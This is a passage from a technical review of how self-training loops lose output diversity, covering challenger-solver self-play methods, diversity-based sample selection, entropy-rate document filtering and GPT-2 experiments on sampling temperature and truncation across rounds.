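In ablations (runs with one component removed) on the larger model, leaving the challenger untrained lowered the maths average from 71.0 to 68.0 and the general average from 38.9 to 37.4. Removing either the preliminary fine-tuning or the difficulty filter lowered the maths average by 1.9 points and the general average by about one point. None of these runs removed the human examples from only the challenger's prompt or only the solver's training, so the gains could come from more varied problems or from practice on thousands of good human ones. Huang and colleagues had already found that adding human-labelled problems to R-Zero's training data worked better than using either source alone.

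R-Few measures diversity directly by counting distinct two-word sequences in the problems. Under R-Zero, this score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, so wording can narrow visibly in some runs, though it did not in those of Dineen and colleagues. The score later rose again, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the problems having become much longer. Under R-Few, both length and score stayed stable, so the human examples preserved variety in wording, but perhaps not in mathematical structure.

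Human examples may also limit the topics of the problems a model writes. Yu and colleagues found that examples from one academic field mostly improved scores in that field, although maths examples helped more widely. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, objects that R-Few pulls problems towards the topics in its human pool and needs continued access to labelled data. Mishra's alternative sorts problems into 128 clusters by meaning and gives the challenger larger rewards for problems in clusters it has seldom visited, with visit counts carried over between rounds. The clusters come from the human-written MATH training set, so this method also relies on human data, as Mishra acknowledges.

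In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a model for 640 steps using ordinary documents instead of labelled problems. The challenger writes each problem from a passage that the solver never receives. The passage also supplies the answer, so the loop doesn't rely on a majority vote. In one comparison, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 43.9 across maths and general reasoning with 20,000 documents and 40.7 without documents.

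The model scored 53.4 in maths and 29.8 in general reasoning with maths documents alone, and 44.4 and 37.0 with general documents. This suggests that the range of source material affects the range of skills, but Liu and colleagues report no direct measure of problem variety. Documents also make the answers more reliable, which could explain much of the gain.

### Two remedies without human data

Where R-Zero compares the wording of problems, R-Diverse compares their solution methods. A code-writing model turns each problem into a short Python function, with the numbers as inputs and neutral variable names in place of apples or houses. An embedding model then compares the functions. Two problems that differ only in their story or numbers should produce nearly identical code.

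The system also stores these embeddings from every round. If M is a new problem's similarity to its closest predecessor and A its average similarity to all of them, the extra penalty is

½ max(0, M − 0.5) + ½ max(0, A − 0.25).

The M term discourages copies of particular problems, and the A term discourages staying in a crowded area. For M = 0.9 and A = 0.45, the penalty is 0.3. R-Diverse's difficulty reward never exceeds 0.5, so such a problem receives at most 0.2. R-Diverse also takes 30% of the solver's training problems from previous rounds to keep the solver from forgetting earlier skills.

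R-Diverse improved in each of five rounds. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 52.6 in maths and the 8-billion-parameter model reached 56.5, compared with R-Zero's best scores of 49.1 and 54.7. Removing the memory component lowered the smaller model's score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing words lowered it by 2.1. The share of problems that GPT-4o judged to be duplicates fell from 59% to 53%, even though the store of earlier problems was growing. This drop is better evidence of diversity than R-Diverse's lower embedding similarity, because the challenger was trained to reduce that similarity.

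A later comparison by Li, Huang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. On Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Diverse's best average over five rounds was 49.8, only 0.7 above R-Zero's.

Vocabulary dropout is simpler. For each batch, the sampler blocks a new random 15% or 25% of the challenger's vocabulary, exempting tokens needed for formatting. At 25%, a phrase of ten different non-exempt tokens has all of them available in only about 6% of batches. The challenger therefore cannot keep reusing one fixed wording, though it can still express the same problem in other words.

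Dineen and colleagues found that, over five rounds, blocking tokens produced about 15 more effective problem types per round than R-Zero, and about 35% higher epiplexity. Blocking 25% of tokens raised the larger model's final maths average from 39.4 to 43.8. In the smaller model, blocking 25% lowered the average from 38.3 to 36.5, but blocking 15% raised it to 39.3. They think larger models have more ways to work around missing tokens. Blocking tokens also lowered the average, from 38.8 to 37.4, when an 8-billion-parameter challenger wrote problems for a 4-billion-parameter solver.

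Since the collapse comes early, strong dropout may matter most at the start. In a test on the larger model, Dineen and colleagues reduced the blocked share from 25% to zero over five rounds. Performance peaked in round 3 instead of round 5 and varied less between rounds.

### Varied problems or better problems?

Some of the gains in benchmark scores may come from better problems rather than more varied ones. Li, Huang and colleagues found that the share of valid problems in R-Zero fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The rest had missing conditions, contradictions or ambiguous definitions. After the difficulty filter, only 27.6% were valid. An ambiguous problem tends to split the solver's answers, and both the reward and the filter favour problems with split answers.

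They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two versions of a set of 1,273 problems. Both versions contained the same 766 valid problems. The other 507 were invalid in the original version, and GPT-5.6-Sol repaired them for the second, keeping the topic and roughly the same difficulty. Training on the repaired set gave a maths average of 49.9, against 46.5 for the original. Repairing problems, without seeking new types, therefore gained 3.4 points, which is about as large as R-Diverse's reported advantage over R-Zero's best round.

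*Survive or Collapse* (2026) reports a similar result for code, using self-play in which the solver predicts the output of Python functions. Removing the check on which proposed problems enter training caused irreversible collapse under every reward design tested.

Vocabulary dropout provides the best evidence that variety helps independently of correctness, because it makes the challenger's answers less reliable. In the larger model's runs, the challenger's stated answer was right for 32% of problems with dropout and 38% without it by round 5. To remove that difference, Dineen and colleagues kept only the final problems from those runs whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed. A fresh 4-billion-parameter model trained on the dropout set averaged 41.3, compared with 38.2 for one trained on the R-Zero set.

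This test is useful but not decisive. Dropout also produces more problems of suitable difficulty, so the amount of training data may have contributed. Some of the benchmarks are also small. On one set of 40 competition problems, the ten-point gain amounts to four more correct answers.

The diversity gain also shrank when Dineen and colleagues counted only problems of suitable difficulty with correct answers. For the larger model, dropout's advantage in Vendi score fell from about 15 to 2.8. For the smaller model, it was still 7.1, with almost the same number of problems in each set (269 and 275). Some, but not all, of the apparent variety therefore came from problems that were faulty or outside the difficulty range.

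The problems may need to be both valid and varied. Li, Huang and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, trains the solver to reject invalid problems and has a frozen copy of the base model compare each new problem with eight others from its batch. The new problem earns no difficulty reward if any of the eight is the same type. A problem whose type makes up 10% of the batch passes this check about 43% of the time, and one whose type makes up 30% passes about 6% of the time. After ten rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 5.8 points above its starting maths score with R-Quest and 11.6 points below it with R-Zero.

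The solver's answers could still narrow while the problems stay varied, because the solver is rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. The results also come mostly from subjects with short, checkable answers. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) still lists the collapse of task variety as an open problem for tasks that have no checker, and warns that a challenger will neglect rare material such as subtle metaphors.

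### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Outside material | Added computing | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Few | About 2,300 or 11,600 human problems with answers | Preliminary fine-tuning and longer prompts | May favour the topics of the human examples |
| SPICE | 20,000 documents | Longer challenger prompts | Needs documents that cover the desired skills |
| R-Diverse | No human problems, but two extra pretrained models | Writing and comparing code for each problem | Suits only problems that translate into code |
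| Vocabulary dropout | None | None beyond normal sampling | More wrong answers, and lower scores in some smaller models |

R-Diverse uses two extra models, with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Even so, a round on Qwen3-4B-Base took about 6 hours, compared with 7.5 for R-Zero. Comparing embeddings is faster than BLEU clustering, and Li, He and colleagues also improved the training pipeline. R-Zero could gain some of that speedup too. R-Quest doesn't call a stronger model during self-play, but it uses GPT-5.6-Sol beforehand to label problems and supply answers.

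The reported gains are hard to compare because they are measured against different rounds of R-Zero. Dropout's 4.4-point gain in the larger model is over R-Zero's fifth round. R-Diverse's 1.8-point gain at the same size is over R-Zero's best round, and would be 3.4 points over its fifth. A developer who can test each round on held-out problems could stop R-Zero at its peak. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this avoids the fall from 49.1 to 42.9, so a diversity remedy is worth the extra work only if it improves enough on 49.1.

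## Selecting varied samples for the next round

A self-training loop usually generates more text than it trains on, so developers can also limit the loss of diversity by keeping varied samples. If a model writes 50 solutions to a question and the loop trains on five, developers can choose five that differ from each other. This needs no new human text and no change to the training method. The main danger is that selecting for variety can favor the most unusual text in a batch, which is often the worst.

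### How DIVE chooses its training pairs

Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, added selection for variety to six rounds of preference training. They first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on human-written solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, or MATH, a harder set. Each round then had five steps:

1. The current model writes 10 or 50 solutions to each training question, at temperature 0.7 with top-p truncation at 0.95.
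2. A program checks the final answers and sorts the solutions into a correct pool and an incorrect pool. Both pools also keep the solutions from all earlier rounds.
3. An outlier detector removes the solutions that differ most from the rest.
4. A greedy algorithm picks up to five solutions from each pool. It starts with a random one, then repeatedly adds whichever remaining solution most increases the diversity of the selected set.
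5. DPO trains the model to prefer the selected correct solutions to the selected incorrect ones. A second term in the loss directly raises the probability of the correct ones.

The algorithm is called greedy because it never reconsiders a choice. There are about 2.1 million ways to pick five solutions from 50, but the greedy method evaluates candidates only 190 times. It scores diversity by distinct n-grams and the distance between embeddings.

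### Why outliers have to go first

A program that checks only final answers will accept garbled reasoning that happens to end in the right number. Such a solution shares few phrases with sound ones and lies far from them in embedding space, so it scores well on diversity. Suppose one of 50 accepted solutions is garbled. A random choice of five includes it 10% of the time, whereas greedy selection for diversity almost certainly does. The garbled solution then makes up a fifth of the accepted examples for that question. A larger pool makes the problem worse, because six rounds of 50 solutions could contain six garbled ones, enough to fill every place after the first.

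Qin and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they maximized diversity alone, and they suspect that outliers were the cause. Outliers are also a problem for k-center selection, which tries to leave no example far from a selected one. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) notes that this method often picks isolated examples.

*Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a related bias in methods that look for a subset of examples with the same average effect on the model as the whole batch. These methods compare each example with a batch that includes it, which inflates the scores of noisy examples. In simulated batches, they picked the noisiest tenth every time. When Chen and colleagues compared each example only with the rest of the batch, their selector picked mislabelled examples at less than a fifth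 of the rate at which they occurred.

DIVE finds outliers with Isolation Forest, which *RIFT* (2026) describes. The algorithm picks a random feature, here one of the numbers in a solution's embedding, and splits the solutions at a random value between the lowest and the highest. It keeps splitting until each solution is alone or a depth limit stops it, then starts again with new random splits. Solutions that take few splits to isolate, on average, are the outliers. If five solutions have the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 20, the first split has an 85% chance of isolating the solution at 20 and no chance of isolating the one at 1, which has neighbours on both sides.

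The detector can't distinguish a garbled solution from a valid one that uses a rare method, since both lie far from the other samples, so it may remove some of the variety that the greedy step is meant to preserve. Qin and colleagues report no run with greedy selection alone, so the size of this trade-off is unknown.

### What DIVE gained

The table gives results with 50 samples per question. Distinct n-grams are for correct answers.

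| Training | GSM8K distinct n-grams | GSM8K pass@1 | GSM8K pass@50 | MATH distinct n-grams | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | 0.309 | 0.718 | 0.975 | 0.612 | 0.186 | 0.606 |
| Pool from all rounds | 0.348 | 0.716 | 0.974 | 0.635 | 0.190 | 0.606 |
| Selection | 0.440 | 0.716 | 0.976 | 0.694 | 0.188 | 0.594 |
| Both | 0.448 | 0.722 | 0.972 | 0.692 | 0.194 | 0.586 |

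With both components, distinct n-grams rose by 45% on GSM8K and 13% on MATH, and pass@1 hardly changed. Selection accounts for most of the increase.

The answers became more varied in wording, but there is no good evidence that functional diversity improved, meaning that extra attempts solved more problems. On MATH, pass@50 fell from 0.606 to 0.586. That would be 100 of the 5,000 test problems, but all 16 accuracy figures for MATH are even thousandths, which suggests that the test used only 500 problems and the difference is ten. With 10 samples per question, pass@50 rose from 0.580 to 0.610.

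Some of the increase in distinct n-grams could also come from shorter answers, since the measure depends on length. Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse, not Short*, list DIVE among the studies that did not control for this. When they used a similar selection method on short stories, the preferred stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones, so they paired only stories whose lengths differed by at most five words. However, the number of distinct equation sequences in DIVE's GSM8K solutions also rose, which shorter wording would not explain.

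The table's figures come from each method's most accurate round, usually between rounds 4 and 6. The table may therefore compare one method after four rounds with another after six, when the second has had more time to lose diversity. The exact size of DIVE's benefit depends on which rounds are compared, but Qin and colleagues' round-by-round results show that its outputs were more diverse than the standard loop's in every round, by a widening margin.

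A larger pool did not reliably help on its own. Sampling 50 solutions instead of 10 in the standard loop reduced the distinct n-gram score from 0.345 to 0.309 on GSM8K and from 0.647 to 0.612 on MATH. This may be because easy questions yield few wrong answers in ten attempts, so the loop can't form all five pairs. Fifty attempts produce more pairs, and so more of the preference training that narrows the outputs. Keeping solutions from all rounds raised the score when there were 50 samples per question. With 10, it made almost no difference on GSM8K and slightly lowered the score on MATH.

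Old solutions were more useful when combined with selection. Qin and colleagues compared two ways of enlarging the pool from 10 to 60 solutions per question over six rounds. One kept the earlier solutions and needed 60 samples in total, while the other drew a larger fresh batch each round and needed 210. Keeping the earlier solutions gave higher diversity on every measure. If a solution method's share had fallen from 10% to 1%, ten solutions from the first round would have a 65% chance of including it, compared with 45% for 60 new ones.

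The standard loop reduced diversity most on easy questions. Diversity among correct answers fell by 44% on questions the model got right at least 80% of the time, compared with 20% on questions it got right less than 20% of the time. DIVE increased diversity at every level of difficulty.

A selection method can only choose among the approaches the model has written. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) say that independent samples are often surface variations of a single strategy. They had Qwen3-4B list several approaches to a programming problem before writing a solution for each. They then trained the model on the correct solutions, using only problems it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts.

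On similarly hard problems from two other benchmarks, pass@64 rose from 5.2% to 17.5% after training on four such solutions per problem. Training on the correct solutions among 64 independent samples raised it only to 6.5%, or 7.9% at a higher temperature. Training on only the incorrect solutions from the varied approaches still raised it to 14.8%. This is much better evidence of functional diversity than DIVE provides, but it covers a single round of training, so it doesn't show whether the diversity would last over more rounds.

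### Filtering documents by repeated phrases

For long documents, a loop can also select for variety within each text. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through six rounds without human text. In each round, the model wrote 80 long documents on a fixed set of 40 topics, and the next model trained on 40 of them. One run kept a random 40, and another kept those with the highest entropy rate, which is roughly the amount of new information per word given the preceding text. Mitchell estimated it as

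H = n log₂ n / (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λₙ),

where n is the number of words and Λᵢ is the length of the shortest phrase starting at word i that has not appeared earlier in the text. Long repeated phrases make the Λ values large and the estimate small.

No word repeats in the string "the red fox ran past a sleeping dog", so all eight Λ values are 1 and H = 8 × 3 / 8 = 3 bits per word.

The string "the fox ran and the fox ran home" also has eight words. The first four are new, so each has a Λ of 1. At the second "the", the shortest phrase that hasn't appeared before is "the fox ran home", so Λ is 4. The next three values are 3, 2 and 1. The total is 14, and H = 24 / 14, or about 1.7 bits per word.

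The estimate tends to be too high for short texts, so Mitchell used the first 1,500 words of each document. Mitchell ranked the documents separately within encyclopedic, scientific, conversational and creative writing, because some kinds of text score higher than others.

After six rounds, compared with documents from the random run, those from the filtered run had 42% more unique three-word sequences, a 30% larger vocabulary, and 19% less repetition of four-word sequences. Their entropy rate was 1.43 bits per word, compared with 0.79 for the random run. One essay from the random run ended by alternating between two nearly identical paragraphs until it reached the length limit.

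Simpler filters did worse over the same six rounds. Unique trigrams rose by 17% when the filter kept the documents that the gzip program compressed least. Keeping the documents with the fewest repeated four-word sequences gave no significant benefit, even though this filter targeted repetition directly.

A possible reason is that a repeated passage of L words adds L(L + 3)/2 to the sum of Λ values. One 100-word repeat therefore adds 5,150, while ten separate 10-word repeats add only 650. Counting repeated four-word sequences gives 97 and 70, which barely separates the two cases. The entropy-rate filter is therefore much stricter about repeated paragraphs, like those in the essay on kindness.

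The filtered run may have trained on longer examples as well as more varied ones, which complicates this explanation. Mitchell cut each selected document where it began to repeat four-word sequences, so documents that stayed varied for longer would have lost less text.

### Effects on quality

Selecting for new phrases could favour incoherent text, so Mitchell used GPT-4o-mini to grade the final documents from 1 to 5, with the source run hidden. Filtered documents scored 2.35 for coherence, against 2.20 for randomly selected ones, and 3.23 against 3.00 for following instructions. Only the difference in following instructions was statistically significant. The filter did not reduce quality, but documents from both runs were fairly incoherent by the last round.

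The filter did not protect the model's other abilities either. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, fell from 73% to about 65% whichever documents the loop kept. Scores on GSM8K and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not differ significantly between runs.

The measured gains are in variety of wording. The runs showed almost no difference when compared using GPT-2 embeddings, so there is no evidence that the filtered model covered a wider range of meanings.

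Each method also had only one six-round run with the 8-billion-parameter model. The significance tests compare 80 documents from one final model with 80 from another, so they can't measure how much the results would vary if the whole loop ran again. Mitchell did find the same pattern with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where the entropy rate ended at 2.91 bits per word with the filter and 2.12 without.

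### Why the filter does not stop the decline

The filter keeps the better half of each batch, however repetitive the whole batch has become. The 40 documents it selected from the original model's output averaged 3.98 bits per word, but after six rounds the model's documents averaged 1.43. The filter also chooses only from the latest batch, so it can't bring back a phrase that no current document contains. Adding documents from earlier rounds to the pool, as DIVE does with solutions, might help.

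Most of the benefit came early. The filtered run pulled ahead in the first round and stayed ahead, but the two runs' rates of decline afterwards did not differ significantly in a statistical model of all six rounds (p = 0.067).

The filter also scores each document separately, so it can't detect phrases repeated across documents. By the last round, word overlap between documents, measured by Self-BLEU, was slightly higher with the filter than without it (0.086 against 0.075). This increase is small compared with the gains within documents, but a developer who wants many different documents would also need a filter that compares them with each other.

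### Why filtering by the model's own uncertainty failed

A third run kept the documents with the highest token entropy, meaning that the model spread its probability most evenly over possible next tokens. This produced no statistically significant improvement over random selection, although it may seem the more natural choice because narrowing is a loss of entropy in the model. Unique trigrams rose by only 7%, vocabulary rose by 4%, and repetition fell by 3%.

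Mitchell attributes the failure to token entropy, which in this loop mostly measured how familiar the model was with a topic. Token entropy varied widely across the original model's documents, with a standard deviation of 2.17, but documents on the same topic scored almost the same, however repetitive they were. After one round of training, every topic was familiar and the standard deviation fell to 0.13. From then on, the scores were so close that ranking documents by them was little better than chance.

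Surplexity, a related score based on how improbable a document's words are under the model, failed in the same way. The spread of its scores shrank by a factor of 9 to 11 after one round.

This appears to contradict *Learning by Surprise* (Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, 2024), which introduced filtering by surprise and found that it worked over ten rounds. In each round, the researchers trained on the 1,000 most surprising documents, those with the highest perplexity under the current model. But they chose these from a pool that contained 15,000 human-written documents as well as everything the models had generated.

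Training Llama2-7B on the selected documents kept word entropy about as high as training it on random human documents, and HellaSwag accuracy was slightly higher. Nearly all of the selected documents were human-written, so the filter worked largely by identifying human text without needing labels. This is useful for text scraped from the web, but Mitchell's loop contained no human text.

Perplexity can also separate better from worse model-written text, provided the scores still vary. Gambetta and colleagues took 10,000 documents written by the original Llama2-7B, sorted them into ten groups by perplexity, and trained a separate model on each group. The higher the perplexity of the training documents, the less the model concentrated its probability on a few tokens. This fits Mitchell's explanation, since the documents came from a model that had not yet trained on its own text.

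High perplexity can also be a sign of nonsense, which is the outlier problem. Gambetta and colleagues suggest setting an upper limit on perplexity when the pool might contain random text. Their method also runs the current model over the whole pool in every round, although scoring only a random subset would reduce the computation. Mitchell's filter needs no model and takes less than 10 milliseconds per document.

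### The same approach with images

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied greedy selection to image generators. The method repeatedly adds the image farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already selected, which approximately maximizes the entropy of the training set. When the pool contained real images and all earlier outputs, this reduced FID, a measure of distance from real images, from 75.7 to 44.7 in the eighth round. As with perplexity filtering, much of the benefit probably came from selecting more real images. On a set of face photographs, 65% of the images selected in that round were real, compared with 12.5% under random selection.

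Selection also helped when the pool held only generated images, though Gambetta and colleagues' result leaves in doubt whether the same is true for text. Shi and colleagues generated twice as many images as they needed and varied the share they kept for training. Removing the most redundant fifth gave the best FID of the settings they tried, 38.2, compared with 49.5 when they kept everything and 56.0 when they kept only 20%. They attribute the poor result at low ratios to having too few training images, but they also warn that greedy selection can stretch the data too far towards the extremes. Their gentler alternative accepts any image far enough from those already selected, and lowers the required distance only when no more images qualify. It did better than greedy selection on the face photographs when each round discarded all earlier images.

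## Training GPT-2 on its own text at different temperatures

A selection method can only choose from the text a model has sampled, and the sampling temperature affects how varied that text is. A small change in one round can grow large over many rounds of training.

### How repeated sharpening works

If each round draws unlimited text at temperature T and the next model fits that text perfectly, one round raises every probability to the power 1/T and then rescales. After g rounds, the exponent is 1/T^g.

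If two options start with a 60/40 split and T = 0.7, five rounds raise the original odds of 1.5 to the power 1/0.7⁵, or 5.95, which gives 1.5^5.95 = 11.2. The split goes from 60/40 to 64/36, 70/30, 77/23, 84/16 and then 92/8. After ten rounds, the second option has less than one chance in a million.

Temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more equal. At T = 1.3, the same split is 53/47 after five rounds. This may be useful when both options are good, but a high temperature also makes bad options more likely. Suppose 100 suitable next tokens share 99% of the probability and 50,000 unsuitable ones share the other 1%. At T = 1.1, the unsuitable tokens have 38% of the probability after five rounds and 89% after ten. Eventually all tokens become equally likely and the text is random.

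This rule applies to each choice of next token, not to whole texts, as *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves. Suppose a text starts with A 60% of the time, followed by one of six equally likely endings, and with B 40% of the time, always followed by the same ending. Sampling tokens at T = 0.7 raises A's share to 64%. Raising the probabilities of whole texts to the power 1/0.7 would instead raise B's share to 55%, because the only text that starts with B is more probable than any single text that starts with A.

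Real loops use finite samples, so chance also changes the probabilities. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) compares the two effects in groups of language-model agents that learn from each other's messages. The larger the group, the closer T has to be to 1 for chance to outweigh temperature. Larger batches should act similarly in self-training, because they reduce the effect of chance but not the sharpening.

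### The "heat death" theory

Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, studied temperature in a loop that never discards data. The model adds an output to the dataset, retrains on everything, and repeats. They assume that the model can match the dataset's distribution to within a small error, and prove what happens in the long run:

- **Below 1**, most outputs become very rare and a few dominate. If the model fits the data almost perfectly, a single output usually takes over.
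- **Above 1**, the model almost never produces some outputs and produces the rest about equally often. This is the "heat death" of the title.
- **At exactly 1**, the probabilities drift only a limited distance, provided that the training errors average out to zero. A larger initial dataset reduces the drift. But errors that consistently favour some outputs can still push the model a long way.

Accumulation therefore greatly slows the damage from temperature but does not prevent it, although it nearly stops the chance loss of variety in the Gaussian example. In Marchi and colleagues' equations without the random noise, a 60/40 split at T = 0.7 reaches 92/8 only when the dataset is about 130 times its original size.

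Enough outside data in every round prevents both outcomes, but Marchi and colleagues give no figure for the amount needed. A simple case gives a rough estimate. Suppose human data are split evenly between two outputs and make up a share h of each round's training data. Each round then multiplies a small imbalance in the model by about (1 − h)/T, so the imbalance shrinks only if h is greater than 1 − T. That requires more than 30% human data at T = 0.7 and more than 10% at T = 0.9.

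Even 30% human data does not remove the distortion. If the human data are split 60/40, a loop at T = 0.7 settles at about 78/22.

Far less outside data can be enough when models sample at T = 1. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, studied simple statistical models refitted to their own samples at this temperature. Without outside data, the models end up producing only a few kinds of output. In some of these models, a single outside data point per round prevents this, however many samples the model generates. Chance variation in the samples pushes the model in a random direction each round, so a weak but steady pull from outside data can keep it from drifting away, whereas a temperature other than 1 pushes it in the same direction every round.

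### The experiment

Srivastava tested how temperature affects the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 over nine rounds of training on its own text. In each round, the current model generated 256 continuations, each up to 176 tokens long, of short passages from five English books. It then trained on the unfiltered continuations for two passes.

The grid covered temperatures from 0.7 to 1.5 and top-p values of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, where 1 means no truncation. It included 20 of the possible combinations, each run with five random seeds. The random draws changed in every round, which avoids the fault that Liu and Han found.

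Every model generated its test text at T = 1 and top-p = 0.95, regardless of the settings used to generate its training text. Using different test settings for each model would have made it hard to separate the effect of the sampler from what the model had learned.

The experiment used four Rényi entropies, whose general formula is

H_α = log₂(Σ p^α) / (1 − α),

where p is a word's share of the text. A higher α gives more weight to common words. Shannon entropy is the limit as α approaches 1, and min-entropy is the limit as α grows without bound. For each measure, Srivastava estimated the training temperature at which the change over nine rounds turned from a loss to a gain.

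| Measure | What one extra bit means | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| Min-entropy (α = ∞) | The most common word's share is halved | 0.927 |
| Collision entropy (α = 2) | Two random words are half as likely to match | 0.962 |
| Shannon entropy (α = 1) | Words are as varied as twice as many equally common ones | 0.997 |
| Richness (α = 0) | The text has twice as many different words | 1.035 |

These figures are for training without truncation. They are interpolated between tested temperatures, so the third decimal place is not reliable. For example, testing more temperatures moved the turning point for collision entropy from 0.949 to 0.962. A repeat with five new seeds and the analysis fixed in advance gave turning points of 0.906, 0.962, 0.999 and 1.032, in the same order.

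The idealized rule instead implies that the first three measures all turn at exactly T = 1 and that richness never changes. Srivastava also simulated a simple list of word probabilities, with 13,000 draws per round and a little probability spread over every word. In that simulation, richness again turned last, at T = 1.129, but the other three measures turned between 0.993 and 1.005. GPT-2's turning points remain unexplained.

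### Fewer words, used more evenly

The GPT-2 model described earlier was trained at T = 1, which is between the turning points. After training, its 13,000-word samples contained 24% fewer distinct words, but their collision entropy was 0.91 bits higher, meaning that two randomly chosen words were 47% less likely to match.

In longer samples of roughly 50,000 to 70,000 words, the share of "the" fell from 4.9% to 1.8%. The ten most common words, including "to", "and" and "of", accounted for all of the fall in the chance of a match. When Srivastava removed the 50 most common words from both texts, all four entropies were lower in the final model, so the rest of the vocabulary had narrowed.

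At T = 1, min-entropy rose by 0.93 bits for single words but fell by 0.83 bits for three-word sequences. Some of the final model's text contained short loops, such as one word three times in a row.

The next table shows results for some of the other settings, using the longer samples. Perplexities are on Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, which was not in the training text, and are multiples of the original model's perplexity.

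| Top-p | T | Different words | Collision entropy (bits) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | −95% | −1.50 | 11.6× |
| 1 | 0.90 | −87% | −0.89 | 7.8× |
| 1 | 1.00 | −43% | +0.94 | 3.8× |
| 1 | 1.10 | +85% | +4.87 | 8.1× |
| 1 | 1.50 | +248% | +7.25 | 109.8× |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | −95% | −1.22 | 22.4× |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | +18% | +2.35 | 14.1× |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | −95% | −1.49 | 11.6× |
| 0.6 | 1.18 | −95% | −1.26 | 37.3× |

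Perplexity rose least at T = 1 without truncation, but it still almost quadrupled. Higher temperatures produced many more distinct words, but the model became much worse at predicting real English.

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) had already found a similar pattern in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*. They trained GPT-2 and the newer SmolLM2 on Wikipedia articles, then on synthetic text for nine rounds, restarting from the original model each time. At a temperature of 0.9, a diversity score that is higher when text repeats fewer phrases fell by about 70% in both models.

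At T = 1 without truncation, GPT-2's score rose from 94.9 to 99.8, further above the 88.8 of human text, and its perplexity doubled. SmolLM2 degraded much less. Its score rose from 90.8 to 91.6, and its perplexity rose by only 10%.

### Claims that a technique "preserves diversity"

In Srivastava's runs at T = 0.98, min-entropy and collision entropy rose while Shannon entropy and richness fell. A developer could truthfully report either an increase or a decrease in diversity at this temperature, depending on the measure. A claim that a technique preserves diversity is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of diversity. At a minimum, it needs one measure that counts rare words and one that depends on common ones.

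Several popular measures would not have revealed the change at T = 1. The scores for distinct two-word and three-word sequences, repeated four-word sequences and Self-BLEU all changed by less than 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A rise in diversity isn't necessarily good either. If the aim is to preserve the original distribution, GPT-2's score of 99.8 in Drayson and colleagues' experiment is a failure, because it is further from the human score than the model's starting score was. Matching the original score would not be enough. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows that a temperature can give the right probability that two outputs match while the probabilities of individual outputs are still wrong. Temperature never changes the ranking of outputs, and it cannot restore an output whose probability has reached zero.

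A model that loses words and uses the rest more evenly has not necessarily got worse. Srivastava saw both changes when training GPT-2 on human-written books, as the model adapted to a particular kind of writing. In one set of runs, this training reduced its perplexity on *Persuasion* by 40%.

### Truncation over several rounds

Truncation compounds over rounds, much as a low temperature does. Suppose a model chooses between 100 equally likely tokens, and each new model fits the truncated text perfectly. With top-p = 0.95, the first round keeps 95 tokens, the second keeps 91, and the ninth keeps 67. With top-p = 0.8, only 16 are left after nine rounds.

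Nine rounds of self-training at T = 1 with top-p = 0.8 removed 95% of the distinct words in GPT-2's longer samples, compared with 43% without truncation. Perplexity rose 22.4-fold at top-p = 0.8 but only 8.1-fold at 0.4, so tighter truncation did not always increase it more.

The truncated models also became more confident as their predictions got worse. In a separate experiment, Srivastava first trained GPT-2 on human text and then ran nine rounds of self-training with top-p = 0.8. The model's uncertainty about the next token in human text fell from the equivalent of 26.3 equally likely options to roughly 2.4, while its perplexity on the same text rose from 50 to 2,189.

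Raising the temperature can offset some of this damage. With top-p = 0.95, final perplexity was 437 at T = 1, 306 at T = 1.0625 and 381 at T = 1.125, but it reached 999 at T = 1.25 and was higher still at higher temperatures. With top-p = 0.6, raising T from 1 to 1.18 brought collision entropy slightly closer to its original value but more than tripled perplexity, so a developer tracking only entropy would have seen an improvement.

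Human text helped far more than any change in temperature. Adding 10% human text to each round at T = 1 and top-p = 0.95 kept final perplexity at 82. Part of the gain may come from extra training, because the human text was added to the synthetic text instead of replacing some of it.

Adding human text in only one round helped much less, unless that round was late. In a further set of runs, perplexity ended at 30.7 times its original value without this addition, 18.1 times with 25% human text in round 1 alone, and 2.3 times with the same share in round 8 alone. The human text came from the same novel as the text used to measure perplexity. In a similar experiment with text from the King James Bible, adding it in round 1 or 3 usually made the final perplexity worse.

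### Other models and languages

Srivastava repeated the temperature tests without truncation on other models. Some runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

| Model | Min-entropy | Collision | Shannon | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, LoRA | 0.884 | 0.932 | 0.950 | 0.961 |
| OLMo-2-1B, LoRA | 0.940 | 1.000 | 1.011 | 1.020 |
| German GPT-2 | 0.984 | 1.004 | 1.030 | 1.055 |
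| Hindi GPT-2 | 1.000 | 1.020 | 1.035 | 1.044 |

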